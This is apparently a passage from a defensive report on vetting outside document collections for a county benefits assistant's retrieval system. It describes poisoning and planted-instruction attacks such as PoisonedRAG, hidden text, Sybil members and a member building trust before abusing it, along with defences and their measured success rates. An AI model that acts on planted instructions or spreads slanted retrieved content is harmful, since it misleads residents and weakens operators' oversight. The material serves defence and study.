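Now suppose two campaigners register two new tenants' groups with the network and give each a page, one as relevant as the charity's second passage and the other as relevant as its third. The network now has seven members, and the cap still allows one passage from each. The five highest relevance scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, the same as when passages were chosen by relevance alone. Security researchers call fake members like these Sybils. Genuine local branches of the charity could have the same effect without deceiving anyone, so a cap works only if the network counts organisations under common control as one member.

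How often a message appears in the retrieved results may matter more than how many sources it comes from. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials with simulated social networks of AI agents. When they held exposure equal, spreading a message across several sources gave it no reliable advantage. Their agents read a social feed instead of search results, so this is only indirect evidence about retrieval.

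Software that looks for similar members to catch fakes can penalise honest ones. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested one such defence, FoolsGold, in a simulation of hospitals training a model together. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose contributions closely resemble each other. It completely neutralised identical fakes, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when each fake added its own random noise, the honest hospitals resembled one another more than the fakes did, so FoolsGold reduced the honest hospitals' weight. The same could happen in a retrieval network, where three honest counties quoting one statute may look more alike than a set of invented tenants' groups.

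Another approach is to check documents against each other. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, which rates information as more credible when several sources support it and discards documents that score too low. In a test with clinical notes and the model DeepSeek-V3, a standard poisoning attack succeeded 97% of the time when the only source was malicious, 79% when malicious sources were a minority among several, and 5% when SecureCollaRAG filtered the documents. A subtler attack on general-knowledge questions still succeeded 27% of the time.

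These results assume that malicious members are fewer than half and act independently, so they don't cover collusion. They also measure only wrong answers. Agreement between sources is reasonable evidence that an answer is correct, but much weaker evidence about norms. The county may be the only member that publishes its own fraud policy, and if most members call the shared-household rule unfair, that may only reflect who joined the network.

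### Scoring members on their record

A network can also learn which members to trust. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, give every source the same starting score of 10. After each answer, a user or an answer key marks it right or wrong. The software estimates how much each retrieved document *d* contributed, for example by leaving out sentences and measuring how far the answer changes. It then updates the reliability score *R* of the document's source:

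$$R\leftarrow\begin{cases}R+f(d) & \text{if the answer was right}\\ R-f(d) & \text{if the answer was wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here *f(d)* is the document's contribution. A separate usefulness score records whether answers actually draw on a source's documents, and it affects how often the system asks that source. Reliability affects the ranking of the passages that come back:

$$\text{final score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}+\alpha\times\text{reliability}$$

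The system first rescales reliability so that the most reliable source scores 1 and the least reliable scores 0. Suppose the least reliable source offers a passage with a relevance of 0.90 and the most reliable offers one with a relevance of 0.60. If α is 0.5, the passage from the more reliable source ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.80 against 0.45. If α is 0.2, the more relevant passage ranks higher, with 0.72 against 0.68.

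To test the system, Lu and colleagues built six sources whose material was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% corrupt. The sources held the same documents, apart from the corruption, in one version of the test and different documents in the other. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly after 500 warm-up questions. The ranges cover two ways of estimating a document's contribution.

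| Model and sources | Corrupt sources, no scores | Corrupt sources, with scores | Clean sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, same documents | 30.6% | 42.7–49.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3B, different documents | 28.7% | 29.9–30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 8B, same documents | 37.4% | 43.3–46.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 8B, different documents | 34.4% | 37.2–37.4% | 49.0% |

Scoring helped a great deal when the sources held the same documents, because the system could learn to use the cleanest copy. When they held different documents, the system gained only 1 to 3 points, since the most reliable source often lacked the relevant page. Organisations usually join a federation because the other members have documents they lack, so the smaller gains are the better guide to how much scoring would help a real network.

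The system keeps its scores on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single member can alter. Like attestation, this prevents tampering with the record but doesn't ensure that the recorded judgements are sound. Questions about fairness have no agreed answers to check against, and users may mark a slanted answer as right because they agree with it. A one-sided member could then raise its reliability score by giving slanted answers.

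A member could also build trust and then abuse it. The experiment didn't test this, because each source's quality stayed fixed, but the update rule would allow it. Suppose a member contributes 0.3 to each of 200 correct answers about forms and opening hours, which raises its score from 10 to 70. It then contributes misleading passages to 100 answers. Even if users catch every one, its score falls only to 40, four times a newcomer's starting score.

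SecureCollaRAG forgets faster because it uses a moving average:

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\rho_{\text{old}}+(1-\beta)\times\text{average credibility of the latest documents}$$

If β is 0.9, a member's score falls from 0.95 to below 0.5 after eight rounds in which its documents rate 0.10. Abuse confined to one topic would still escape notice. If 19 of a member's documents rate 0.95 and one on the shared-household rule rates 0.10, the average is 0.91. Scoring each topic separately would expose the problem, but each score would then rest on fewer answers.

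### When one model's text becomes another's source

Members of a federation may not have written their own documents. In one version of the Flower system, the orchestrator sends the question to another company's model, Amazon's Nova Micro, and adds its answer to the retrieved passages. This raised a small model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 39% to 57%. The added text helped here, but a change this large shows how strongly one company's model can influence another's answers.

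On the open web this can happen without the operator choosing it. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by its Grok model. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in some of its answers. If ChatGPT relies on these articles and doesn't just cite them, a change xAI makes to Grok could alter the answers of OpenAI's assistant.

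AI-written pages are already common among the sources that assistants use. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran a detector on pages that ChatGPT had cited for about 1,000 questions, most of which asked for the best product, place or person in some category. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

Search software may favour AI-written pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written articles one at a time. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed close to 68% with a word-matching ranker and rose slightly with a ranker based on a language model. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed that most of the evidence now came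 from AI-written articles. These articles were summaries of the original pages with added search keywords, which helps explain both their high ranking and the stable accuracy.

An assistant may rely even more heavily on its own earlier text. Druck and Smith had a model answer a question ten times, turned one of the answers into an article, added the article to the sources and repeated the process. They also tried replacing the original sources directly. Across 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with all ten answers essentially the same. This didn't happen when they added no articles. In one set of simulations, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Differences in quality explained only part of the gap.

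Suppose the county's assistant drafts help pages that staff add to the shared collection. It might go from suggesting a variety of advice agencies to suggesting the same few, which aren't necessarily the best. In the simulations, some names that had appeared in every answer eventually disappeared. The researchers added no new human writing during them, which probably made convergence more likely, and they haven't yet tested whether a model favours articles by a different model.

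Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, come closer to testing a feedback loop between organisations. They gave small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, models had written 90% of the pool, and the distance between the three models' average answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5 on the researchers' scale. Part of that fall may be due to sample size, because each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and large random samples resemble each other more than small ones do. The experiment makes convergence between different companies' models plausible, but with only one question and three older models, it doesn't show how current assistants would behave.

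### What happens when agents read a shared feed

Social networks for AI agents offer a larger but messier test of whether shared content changes behaviour. The best known is Moltbook, where agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, reports that they converged on the norms of their communities and drifted from their stated personas. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found strong social influence on a similar network, Chirper.ai.

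The Moltbook findings may be compatible, because an agent can pick up a community's manner of posting without changing what it posts about. But the studies are observational, and no one controlled which posts the agents read. Agents that read the same posts may also share a model or similar instructions, which could make them behave alike without any influence from the feed.

Controlled experiments give clearer but narrower results. In *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents browsing a feed of 48 items chose almost entirely from the first few, and visible likes affected their choices only among those. This suggests that ranking rules matter a great deal in a shared system. Usman and Williamson found that agents reading a feed ranked by their peers' votes came to use similar words, but their opinions generally did not converge. Operators who tracked only their assistants' wording could therefore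 report a norm shift when the assistants' opinions hadn't changed.

### Whether anyone has measured drift across organisations

No published study appears to have measured norm drift across real organisations over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents in a common environment adapt to one another until their conventions no longer match the facts or the task. It offers a framework for thinking about this risk but doesn't measure it. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) takes repeated measurements of the text in Moltbook's feed, but doesn't test whether the agents reading that feed change what they refuse or which positions they take.

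The nearest evidence from a real deployment comes from a single firm. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked the stability of the firm's agent and found that it changed in a few steps. Two of these coincided with software releases in April and late July, but nothing in the firm's change log explained a third, in late May. The study doesn't trace that step to retrieved content. But a county in a federation could easily see a similar unexplained change, because an edit to another member's documents would leave no entry in the county's own log.

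To measure drift across a network, several members would have to run the same probe set on the same dates for months and record which version of each document reached the prompt. They would also need to run the probes on a frozen copy of the corpus to rule out model updates as the cause.

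## Deciding whether to accept an outside corpus

An operator has the most control over an outside document before adding it to the index, but researchers have largely neglected that stage. Of the 135 works on RAG security that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin in the corpus and only four describe defences that begin there. Two of those four are about tracing a bad answer back to the passages that caused it, and the other two are about checking or recording what comes in. The procedure below therefore combines official advice with lessons from the experiments already described, and no one has tested it as a whole.

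Suppose a national advice service offers the county 40,000 documents on housing and benefits, including guides, template letters, case summaries and campaign articles.

### Naming an owner and recording provenance

The county first names one person to decide whether to add the collection and to take responsibility for it afterwards. Without this owner, the technical staff may check only that the files load, while the policy staff assume that someone has read them. The owner shouldn't be whoever negotiated the partnership, since that person has a reason to want the collection approved. Naming an owner makes responsibility clear but doesn't identify problems in the documents, and approval is only a formality if the owner lacks the time to review the collection or the power to reject it.

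To document the collection's provenance, the owner then records each document's author, date, original source and licence, and whether a language model wrote any of it. The owner also records who can edit the collection, whether a second person checks each edit, and how often updates arrive. The most detailed official advice on such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of it concerns training data, but the methods work equally well for a document collection.

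One of these methods is the cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one character produces a different code, so the county can tell whether the page it received is the one the service published. A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign the file, and the NSA recommends that whoever makes each revision sign it. An append-only ledger preserves the history of changes. Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file, and they can record the document's origin and edits.

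These records catch unexplained changes and documents of unknown origin. They don't show that a document is true or balanced, a limit the NSA acknowledges for Content Credentials. Someone with a stolen login may be able to sign a false page. Hashes also create work, since 800 will change each month if the service edits 2% of its documents, and most of those edits will be trivial. The ledger should hold hashes and version numbers instead of full text, because the county may later have to delete personal information from a document.

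A predictable update schedule can help an attacker. The NSA warns that someone can edit a public site just before a scheduled copy, and the copy will keep the edit even if the site's editors soon reverse it. The county can copy the collection at irregular times or ask the service to review edits before releasing them.

The county should also check whether the collection contains documents or only links. When a linked site's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and replace the page the county approved. The NSA estimates that, for large training collections made of links, buying enough lapsed addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000 and sometimes only $60.

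### Scanning for hidden text and instructions

Next, software looks for text that a reader wouldn't see and for instructions aimed at the assistant. The classification of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how attackers may hide instructions in invisible parts of a document, encode them, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to another page for the rest. A simple check is to compare the text extracted from a file with the text on the displayed page. Any extra text needs an explanation, but it may be harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

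The scan catches crude attacks with little effort, but it can't inspect a page outside the collection, and it does little against false claims in ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues found that many filters rely on planted text looking unusual, whereas recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus. False alarms also take staff time. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, the county's staff would have 400 to read.

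Some of the flagged instructions will be legitimate, such as the service's rules for its own volunteers. The owner should keep a list of pages that contain legitimate instructions for testing, since removing every instruction would also remove the guides that tell residents how to fill in a form.

### What a random sample can show

The county can't read 40,000 documents, so staff read a random sample of 300. Suppose they find nothing false or planted. If a proportion *p* of the collection were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good documents would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The largest proportion that is still consistent with the clean sample at 95% confidence satisfies:

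$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The collection could therefore still contain up to about 400 bad documents, or 1%. That limit assumes that staff recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles to about 800.

A targeted attack needs far fewer planted documents. *PoisonedRAG* used five per question, *DiscourseFlip* used ten per topic, and some later attacks needed only one. The table shows how likely the county is to draw at least one planted document.

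| Planted documents among 40,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 38,000 |
| 5 | 3.7% | About 18,000 |
| 10 | 7.3% | About 10,400 |
| 400 | 95% | About 300 |

To have a good chance of drawing one of five planted documents, staff would have to read nearly half the collection, and they might not recognise it as planted. Reading a larger sample to rule out an attack is therefore a poor use of their time.

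The same sample is much better for detecting general slant. Suppose 60 of the 300 documents take a position on housing policy, and 48 of those favour tenants. An estimated 80% of all such documents in the collection then favour tenants, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This result helps the owner see which subjects need a closer look, but it doesn't make the service unsuitable.

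### Counting positions topic by topic

A collection's slant may be harmless overall but dominate one subject, so the county next counts the documents on each contested topic. Suppose a search finds 600 documents about shared households, of which 340 are guides that take no position, 221 argue against the county's rule and 39 defend it. The 260 that take a position are only 0.65% of the collection, so a random sample of 300 documents would include about two of them.

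The count should include the county's existing documents, since the retriever will draw from both sets. If the county already has 15 articles on each side, adding the outside corpus will raise the proportion opposed from 50% to 81% (236 of 290). A language model can do the first sorting, as long as people check a sample of its labels from every topic.

Counting reveals an imbalance that no single document shows, but it misses slant from tone or omission, as well as planted documents on topics nobody thought to count. It also can't show how the assistant will use the documents, because the retriever may pass over most of the 221 critical articles or select them for nearly every question.

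### Setting limits before the test

The owner now decides how much change the county will accept, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if a popular partner's documents reduce refusals by 3 points, it is tempting to decide that 3 points is acceptable.

The county can choose a limit by converting percentages into cases. If residents make 500 requests a year that the assistant should refuse, a fall of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate means ten more cases of improper help. The county might tolerate ten vague answers about lodgers, but not ten forged tenancy agreements. For the most serious requests, it may decide to stop the import after any repeated failure.

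The limit also has to be large enough for the test to check. If the margin of error is 3 points, the county can't show that refusals have fallen by less than 2 points. It then needs to add questions or loosen the limit, and the owner should record which option the county chose.

Limits guard against the temptation to excuse a bad result, but they don't cover any norm for which the county didn't write one. The official documents described below contain no numbers the county could copy as limits.

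### Testing in quarantine

The county loads the collection into an isolated copy of the assistant that residents can't reach and that can't send messages or alter records. It then runs the paired comparison described earlier, with and without the new documents. Only this step catches changes in the assistant's behaviour, such as refusals weakened by warning pages. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend basing defences on provenance, behaviour across many questions and the causal influence of documents, rather than on how unusual the text looks.

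The test misses problems that appear only on questions it doesn't include. For example, an attacker may be able to plant five documents about one landlord without changing any of the averages. The test also covers only the quarantined version of the corpus. If the county can't copy a federated source, a test shows only how the live collection affected answers on the day of the test.

Suppose the quarantine test gives the following results. The intervals treat the questions as independent, and a positive stance score means the assistant sides with tenants.

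| Measure | Questions | Limit | Change, with 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 800 | Fall of 2 points | −0.5 points (−1.7 to +0.7) | Within |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 600 | Rise of 3 points | +1.0 points (−0.6 to +2.6) | Within |
| Disputed claims attributed to a source | 200 | Fall of 5 points | −5.0 points (−9.9 to −0.1) | Unclear |
| Stance on the shared-household rule | 120 | 0.10 either way | +0.24 (+0.15 to +0.33) | Outside |
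| Stance on eviction rules | 120 | 0.10 either way | +0.02 (−0.05 to +0.08) | Within |

A measure passes only if its whole interval lies within the limit, and it fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, as it does for attribution, the county needs a larger test. An average change within the limit isn't enough, because a small test could produce one by luck.

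The county approves the collection only if every measure passes. Adding measures makes the county more likely to hold back a harmless collection, which could fail any of them by chance, but no more likely to approve one that breaks one of the limits.

### Approving, restricting or refusing

The collection can't go in unchanged, because the assistant's stance on the shared-household rule is clearly outside the limit. The owner first checks whether the critical articles contain new evidence that would justify the change in stance. Suppose they contain only arguments that were already well known.

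Most of the 40,000 documents cause no measured problem, so the county does not refuse them all. It holds back the 260 articles that take a position on the rule (39 supporting, 221 critical) and keeps the 340 guides, which residents need. Removing both sides preserves the topic's existing balance, and the county does not have to decide which side's arguments residents should see.

The county then has to test the reduced collection, because the assistant will retrieve other documents in place of the removed ones, and these may have the same outlook. It uses new questions, because if it kept removing documents and repeating the same test, the collection would eventually pass by luck.

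On 120 new questions about the rule, eight answers move one step towards the tenants' side and four move one step away. The change is +0.03, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.09, so it passes. On 800 new attribution questions, 60 answers lose their attribution and 44 gain one. The attribution rate falls by 2.0 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.5 to a rise of 0.5, which also passes. The other measures stay within their limits, so the owner approves 39,740 documents and records the reason for withholding the rest.

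Refusing would make more sense if several unrelated topics had failed, or if the service couldn't say who edits its pages. The sample couldn't rule out planted documents, so the county still needs controls that limit what a bad document can do after the collection is approved.

### Fixing the next review

The approval should expire, perhaps after six months. If nobody reviews the collection by then, the county stops searching it or returns to the last approved version. Events such as a new model, a change in who can edit the collection, or a large batch of documents on a contested topic should prompt an earlier review.

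Regular reviews catch gradual drift but miss whatever happens between them. For an outside library, the speed of a change is a weak guide to its cause. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a system's performance more likely reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones more likely reflect an attack. But a legitimate import of 40,000 documents can change answers overnight, and a campaigner can change them slowly by adding two articles a month. The county should investigate any change beyond its limits, whatever its speed.

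### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets binding requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An assistant that only explains benefit rules may not count as high-risk, but one that helps staff decide claims probably would.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex published on 24 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market get a grace period until their design changes significantly. The amending law's explanatory text doesn't say whether importing a large outside corpus counts as such a change, so an operator relying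 on the grace period should get legal advice before importing one.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". It describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, which doesn't fit a document planted in a search index. However, it also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and that wording seems broad enough to cover planted documents. The wording wouldn't cover an invited partner whose honest articles change the assistant's position.

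The robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act might cover the partner's articles. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use the term "non-adversarial robustness" for changes in output that arise when the input data shift, including when a model's own output feeds back into its data. One could argue that a new library is such a shift, but Article 15 doesn't mention refusals, neutrality or attribution.

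Data protection law already applies wherever documents contain personal data, as the service's case summaries might. The joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) explains how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to RAG in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). This guidance is the authorities' interpretation of the binding regulation.

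According to the DSK, an operator that connects another organisation's document database must check that the use is lawful and that the data are suitable and accurate. It must check the results obtained with the data in the same way. The DSK adds that web search regularly fails to meet these requirements, and that operators should avoid unknown or untrustworthy sources and must regularly recheck whether documents are current and complete. An operator may also need to decide which of its internal and external sources take priority. This guidance is meant to protect personal data, so it doesn't cover a campaign article that names nobody, however much the article changes the assistant's answers.

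### What official guidance recommends

The remaining documents are advisory, although a contract or a procurement rule can make them binding. The NSA advises organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in and to consider requiring a formal certificate from the provider. Its guidance comes closest to addressing norms in a passage on statistical bias, which recommends that training data represent all the information relevant to a topic. It also cites Executive Order 14179 as requiring US government bodies to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but offers no test for whether retrieved documents have introduced such a bias.

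NIST describes the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base and notes that a single planted document can serve several of an attacker's aims. It defines an integrity attack as one that makes a system fail at its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, which would include a deliberate norm shift. Its classification does not cover changes that occur without an attacker. NIST warns that current protections "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques" and suggests designing systems on the assumption that untrusted sources may contain planted instructions.

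EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline requirements for the whole life of a system (ETSI, 2026). Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) defines data poisoning as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. That definition doesn't cover a search index, so a county that asks a supplier to comply with the standard should add in writing that it expects the same protection for the index.

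OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, comes closest to addressing norms. Its 2025 entry on data and model poisoning is mainly about the data that shape a model, but its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses includes "behavior alteration", the risk that retrieval makes answers more accurate but less empathetic, and recommends monitoring for it. This harm can occur without an attacker or false information. The entry sets no limits and doesn't cover changes in refusals or political positions.

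An operator could therefore follow all of this advice without ever measuring whether an outside corpus changed what the assistant refuses or which side it takes. Anyone reviewing how well a corpus was vetted and added should ask for those measurements separately from the security and data protection paperwork.

### Contract terms

A contract can give the county information and powers that its own checks can't supply.

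| Term | What the county should ask for | What the term leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of edits on listed topics, and immediate notice of urgent corrections, new editors or a change of ownership | The service may not realise that an edit matters |
| Signed versions | Numbered, signed releases with a list of changed documents | A signed document can still be wrong or one-sided |
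| Audit | Access to the edit history, the editorial policy and information about funding, with a right to test the documents and publish the results | County staff need time to use this access |
| Withdrawal | The right to stop using any document at once, and prompt notice when the service retracts one | Copies may survive in summaries or the assistant's memory |
| Liability | A clear statement of who pays if either side breaks these terms | Compensation may come long after a resident loses support |

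The notice period shouldn't delay urgent corrections. If the service discovers that a page gives the wrong appeal deadline, the county needs the correction that day. Factual corrections can go through a separate route, with a quick check that each one changes nothing else.

When a licence ends, publishers often want every copy deleted, but the county needs the approved version to investigate old answers and measure later drift. The parties should settle this conflict at the start. The contract can let the county keep a sealed copy for those purposes, outside the search index, for as long as data protection law allows.

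Each party should be liable for what it controls. The service can promise that it reviewed its pages and knew of no tampering, which is close to the certificate that the NSA recommends. Such a certificate covers only data known to be compromised, so an undetected planted page wouldn't breach it. The service can't reasonably promise how the county's assistant will answer, because the county chose the model, the instructions and the retriever. A contract between the two also doesn't relieve the county of its duties to residents.

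### The cost of strict admission

Critics can fairly object that a procedure like this favours large publishers. A national legal publisher has lawyers, signed releases and an editorial manual, while a tenants' group with two volunteers may have none of these. NSA advice adds to the imbalance. It recommends authoritative sources wherever possible and, for material collected from the web, suggests trusting information that appears on many sites. A local group may be the only source on how one landlord treats tenants, so its most useful page would look unreliable by that test.

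The county can reduce the burden on small partners without weakening the tests. It can hash and sign their files when they arrive, since the NSA already recommends signing a dataset at that point. It can also run the scan and the quarantine test at its own expense and scale liability to what each partner can afford. The limits on changes in behaviour should be the same for everyone, because a publisher's size doesn't show whether its documents are balanced. If the county records how many large and small organisations it refuses, and why, it can check whether the procedure excludes small ones in practice.

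Strict admission can also make answers stale. If edits arrive evenly and the county reviews them once a quarter, the average edit waits about 45 days. An assistant that quotes an old income limit for six weeks may do more harm than one that repeats a slightly slanted article. The county can set the delay by topic. It can admit routine changes to opening hours or forms after an automatic scan, and hold edits on contested rules until a person reads them. Someone could still put an argument on a page about forms, so staff should also check a sample of the automatically admitted edits.

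Refusing an outside corpus can lead the assistant to present the office's position as the only one, because the county's rulebook isn't neutral about the county's own rules. Refusing good documents can also make the assistant's answers on a subject easier to manipulate, since attacks in the poisoning experiments succeeded much less often once the corpus held more correct material. The owner should therefore test the existing corpus against the same targets and record what residents would lose by a refusal, such as the 340 guides that no other source in the index could replace.

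## Limiting what accepted documents can do and removing harmful ones

The county approved 39,740 documents after reading only a few hundred, so some bad ones may have been accepted, and the advice service can edit good ones later. Software can limit the damage by controlling which passages reach the model and how the model uses them. If answers change anyway, staff have to find the documents that caused the change and remove them, along with any copies.

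### Reserving places for each side

Yang and colleagues, who showed that accurate but one-sided documents shift an assistant's positions, also built a defence. The retriever ranks 50 passages, and a small classifier running on the operator's computer labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. Software then passes the model the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If the top 20 don't contain enough of one kind, the software searches ranks 21 to 50, then fills any remaining places in rank order. The prompt also includes a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

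The table shows the stance scores with Claude Opus 4.8 at the two highest shares of added documents.

| Added documents | Share of topic's debate documents | No defence | Instruction only | Reserved places only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
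| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the benefit came from the reserved places. The instruction alone had little effect, probably because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the prompt. At the lowest share tested, 6.4%, the full method's benefit was not statistically reliable.

Labelling 20 passages took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took about a second, or 16%. In a test without slanted documents, the method barely changed accuracy but raised an automated rating from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for how well answers covered the arguments.

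The software doesn't try to identify planted documents, so it works equally well on a campaigner's forgeries and the charity's honest articles. In the supporting corpus, the balanced selections still contained an average of 1.2 planted documents, down from 1.7.

A quota can't help much when one side is missing. On whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription, the classifier found no neutral passage in the top 50. A third supporting passage was used instead, and the answer supported the proposition. Only 10 of 420 selections missed their quota, and all 10 lacked only neutral text, because the material came from a website that sets out both sides. A county may have only one page defending its own rule, or none, and critics would then fill most of the places as before. The county should log every unfilled quota to identify which subjects need more documents.

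The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, but in the supporting corpus, 30% of questions had at least one wrong label among the five selected passages. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents argued for the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposing. The model received four supporting passages and no opposing ones, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four. An attacker who understood the classifier might be able to cause such errors deliberately, but the researchers did not test this.

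Finally, some positions don't deserve equal space. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with no widely accepted answer. Suppose 18 of the top 20 passages report evidence that a vaccine is safe, while those ranked 19th and 20th claim that it is dangerous. Ordinary retrieval of five passages would leave out both false claims, but reserved places would let them in. The county should therefore reserve places only for questions on which it wants a neutral answer. Software would have to recognise those questions in residents' own words, which is another possible source of error.

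### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents one passage from affecting how the model reads another. The model answers the question separately for each passage. In one version, software counts the keywords in these answers, discards the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's word-by-word predictions across passages.

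For some questions, this design gives a mathematical guarantee. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because each passage's answer counts as one vote. Suppose the retriever passes on *k* passages and at most *k′* of them are bad. The bad passages can displace at most *k′* good ones, so *k* − *k′* good passages remain. If *n*<sub>1</sub> of these vote for the leading answer and *n*<sub>2</sub> for the runner-up, the leading answer is safe when:

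$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

Suppose the prompt has room for ten passages about an appeal deadline and at most two are bad. Of the eight good ones, five say one month, two are out of date and say 14 days, and one gives no deadline. One month leads 14 days by three, so two bad passages can't change the result, whatever they contain. If a third bad passage replaced the one that gives no deadline, the lead among the good passages would still be three, but the three bad passages could create a tie by saying 14 days.

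When one passage in ten was bad, Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. In tests with actual attacks, planted instructions succeeded on 66% to 97% of short-answer questions without the defence and on at most 15% with it. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad, so it would not hold against the original *PoisonedRAG* attack, which filled almost every place in the prompt. A cap on passages per organisation would help by keeping the bad ones in the minority.

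RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It can also miss connections between passages. If one passage gives the shared-household rule and another gives an exception for carers, no answer based on a single passage will contain both. Reading passages in small groups reduces this problem but weakens the guarantee, because one bad passage then affects its whole group.

The method also does little to protect neutrality, since combining the answers favours whichever side has more passages.

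*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses contradictions between passages instead of votes. It checks every pair of passages and finds the largest set in which no two contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose passages rank higher in the search results. It can search for the largest set directly when there are up to about 20 passages, and can work from samples when there are more.

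Using rank to break ties makes sense only if rank reflects reliability. A web search engine may take a site's reputation into account, but the county's retriever measures only similarity to the question. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Contested questions pose another problem, because if the software treats arguments for and against the rule as contradictions, the largest consistent set will contain only the majority's side.

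### Filtering passages that look out of place

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *TrustRAG* that an attacker's documents about one question tend to resemble each other closely. Their software sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by meaning and discards a group whose members are suspiciously similar in meaning and wording. The model then writes out information from its training about the question, compares it with the remaining passages, and selects the information that appears reliable.

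A single planted document forms no group to detect, so protection depends on what the model learned in training. On questions that require combining facts, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 68% of the time against Mistral Nemo without a defence, 54% after grouping alone, and 13% after both steps. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 78%. But the model could answer 57% of these questions without any documents, whereas it probably couldn't give the county's income limit. If it learned last year's figure in training, it may reject the correct new page. That could make TrustRAG less useful for the recent or local information that operators most need from retrieval.

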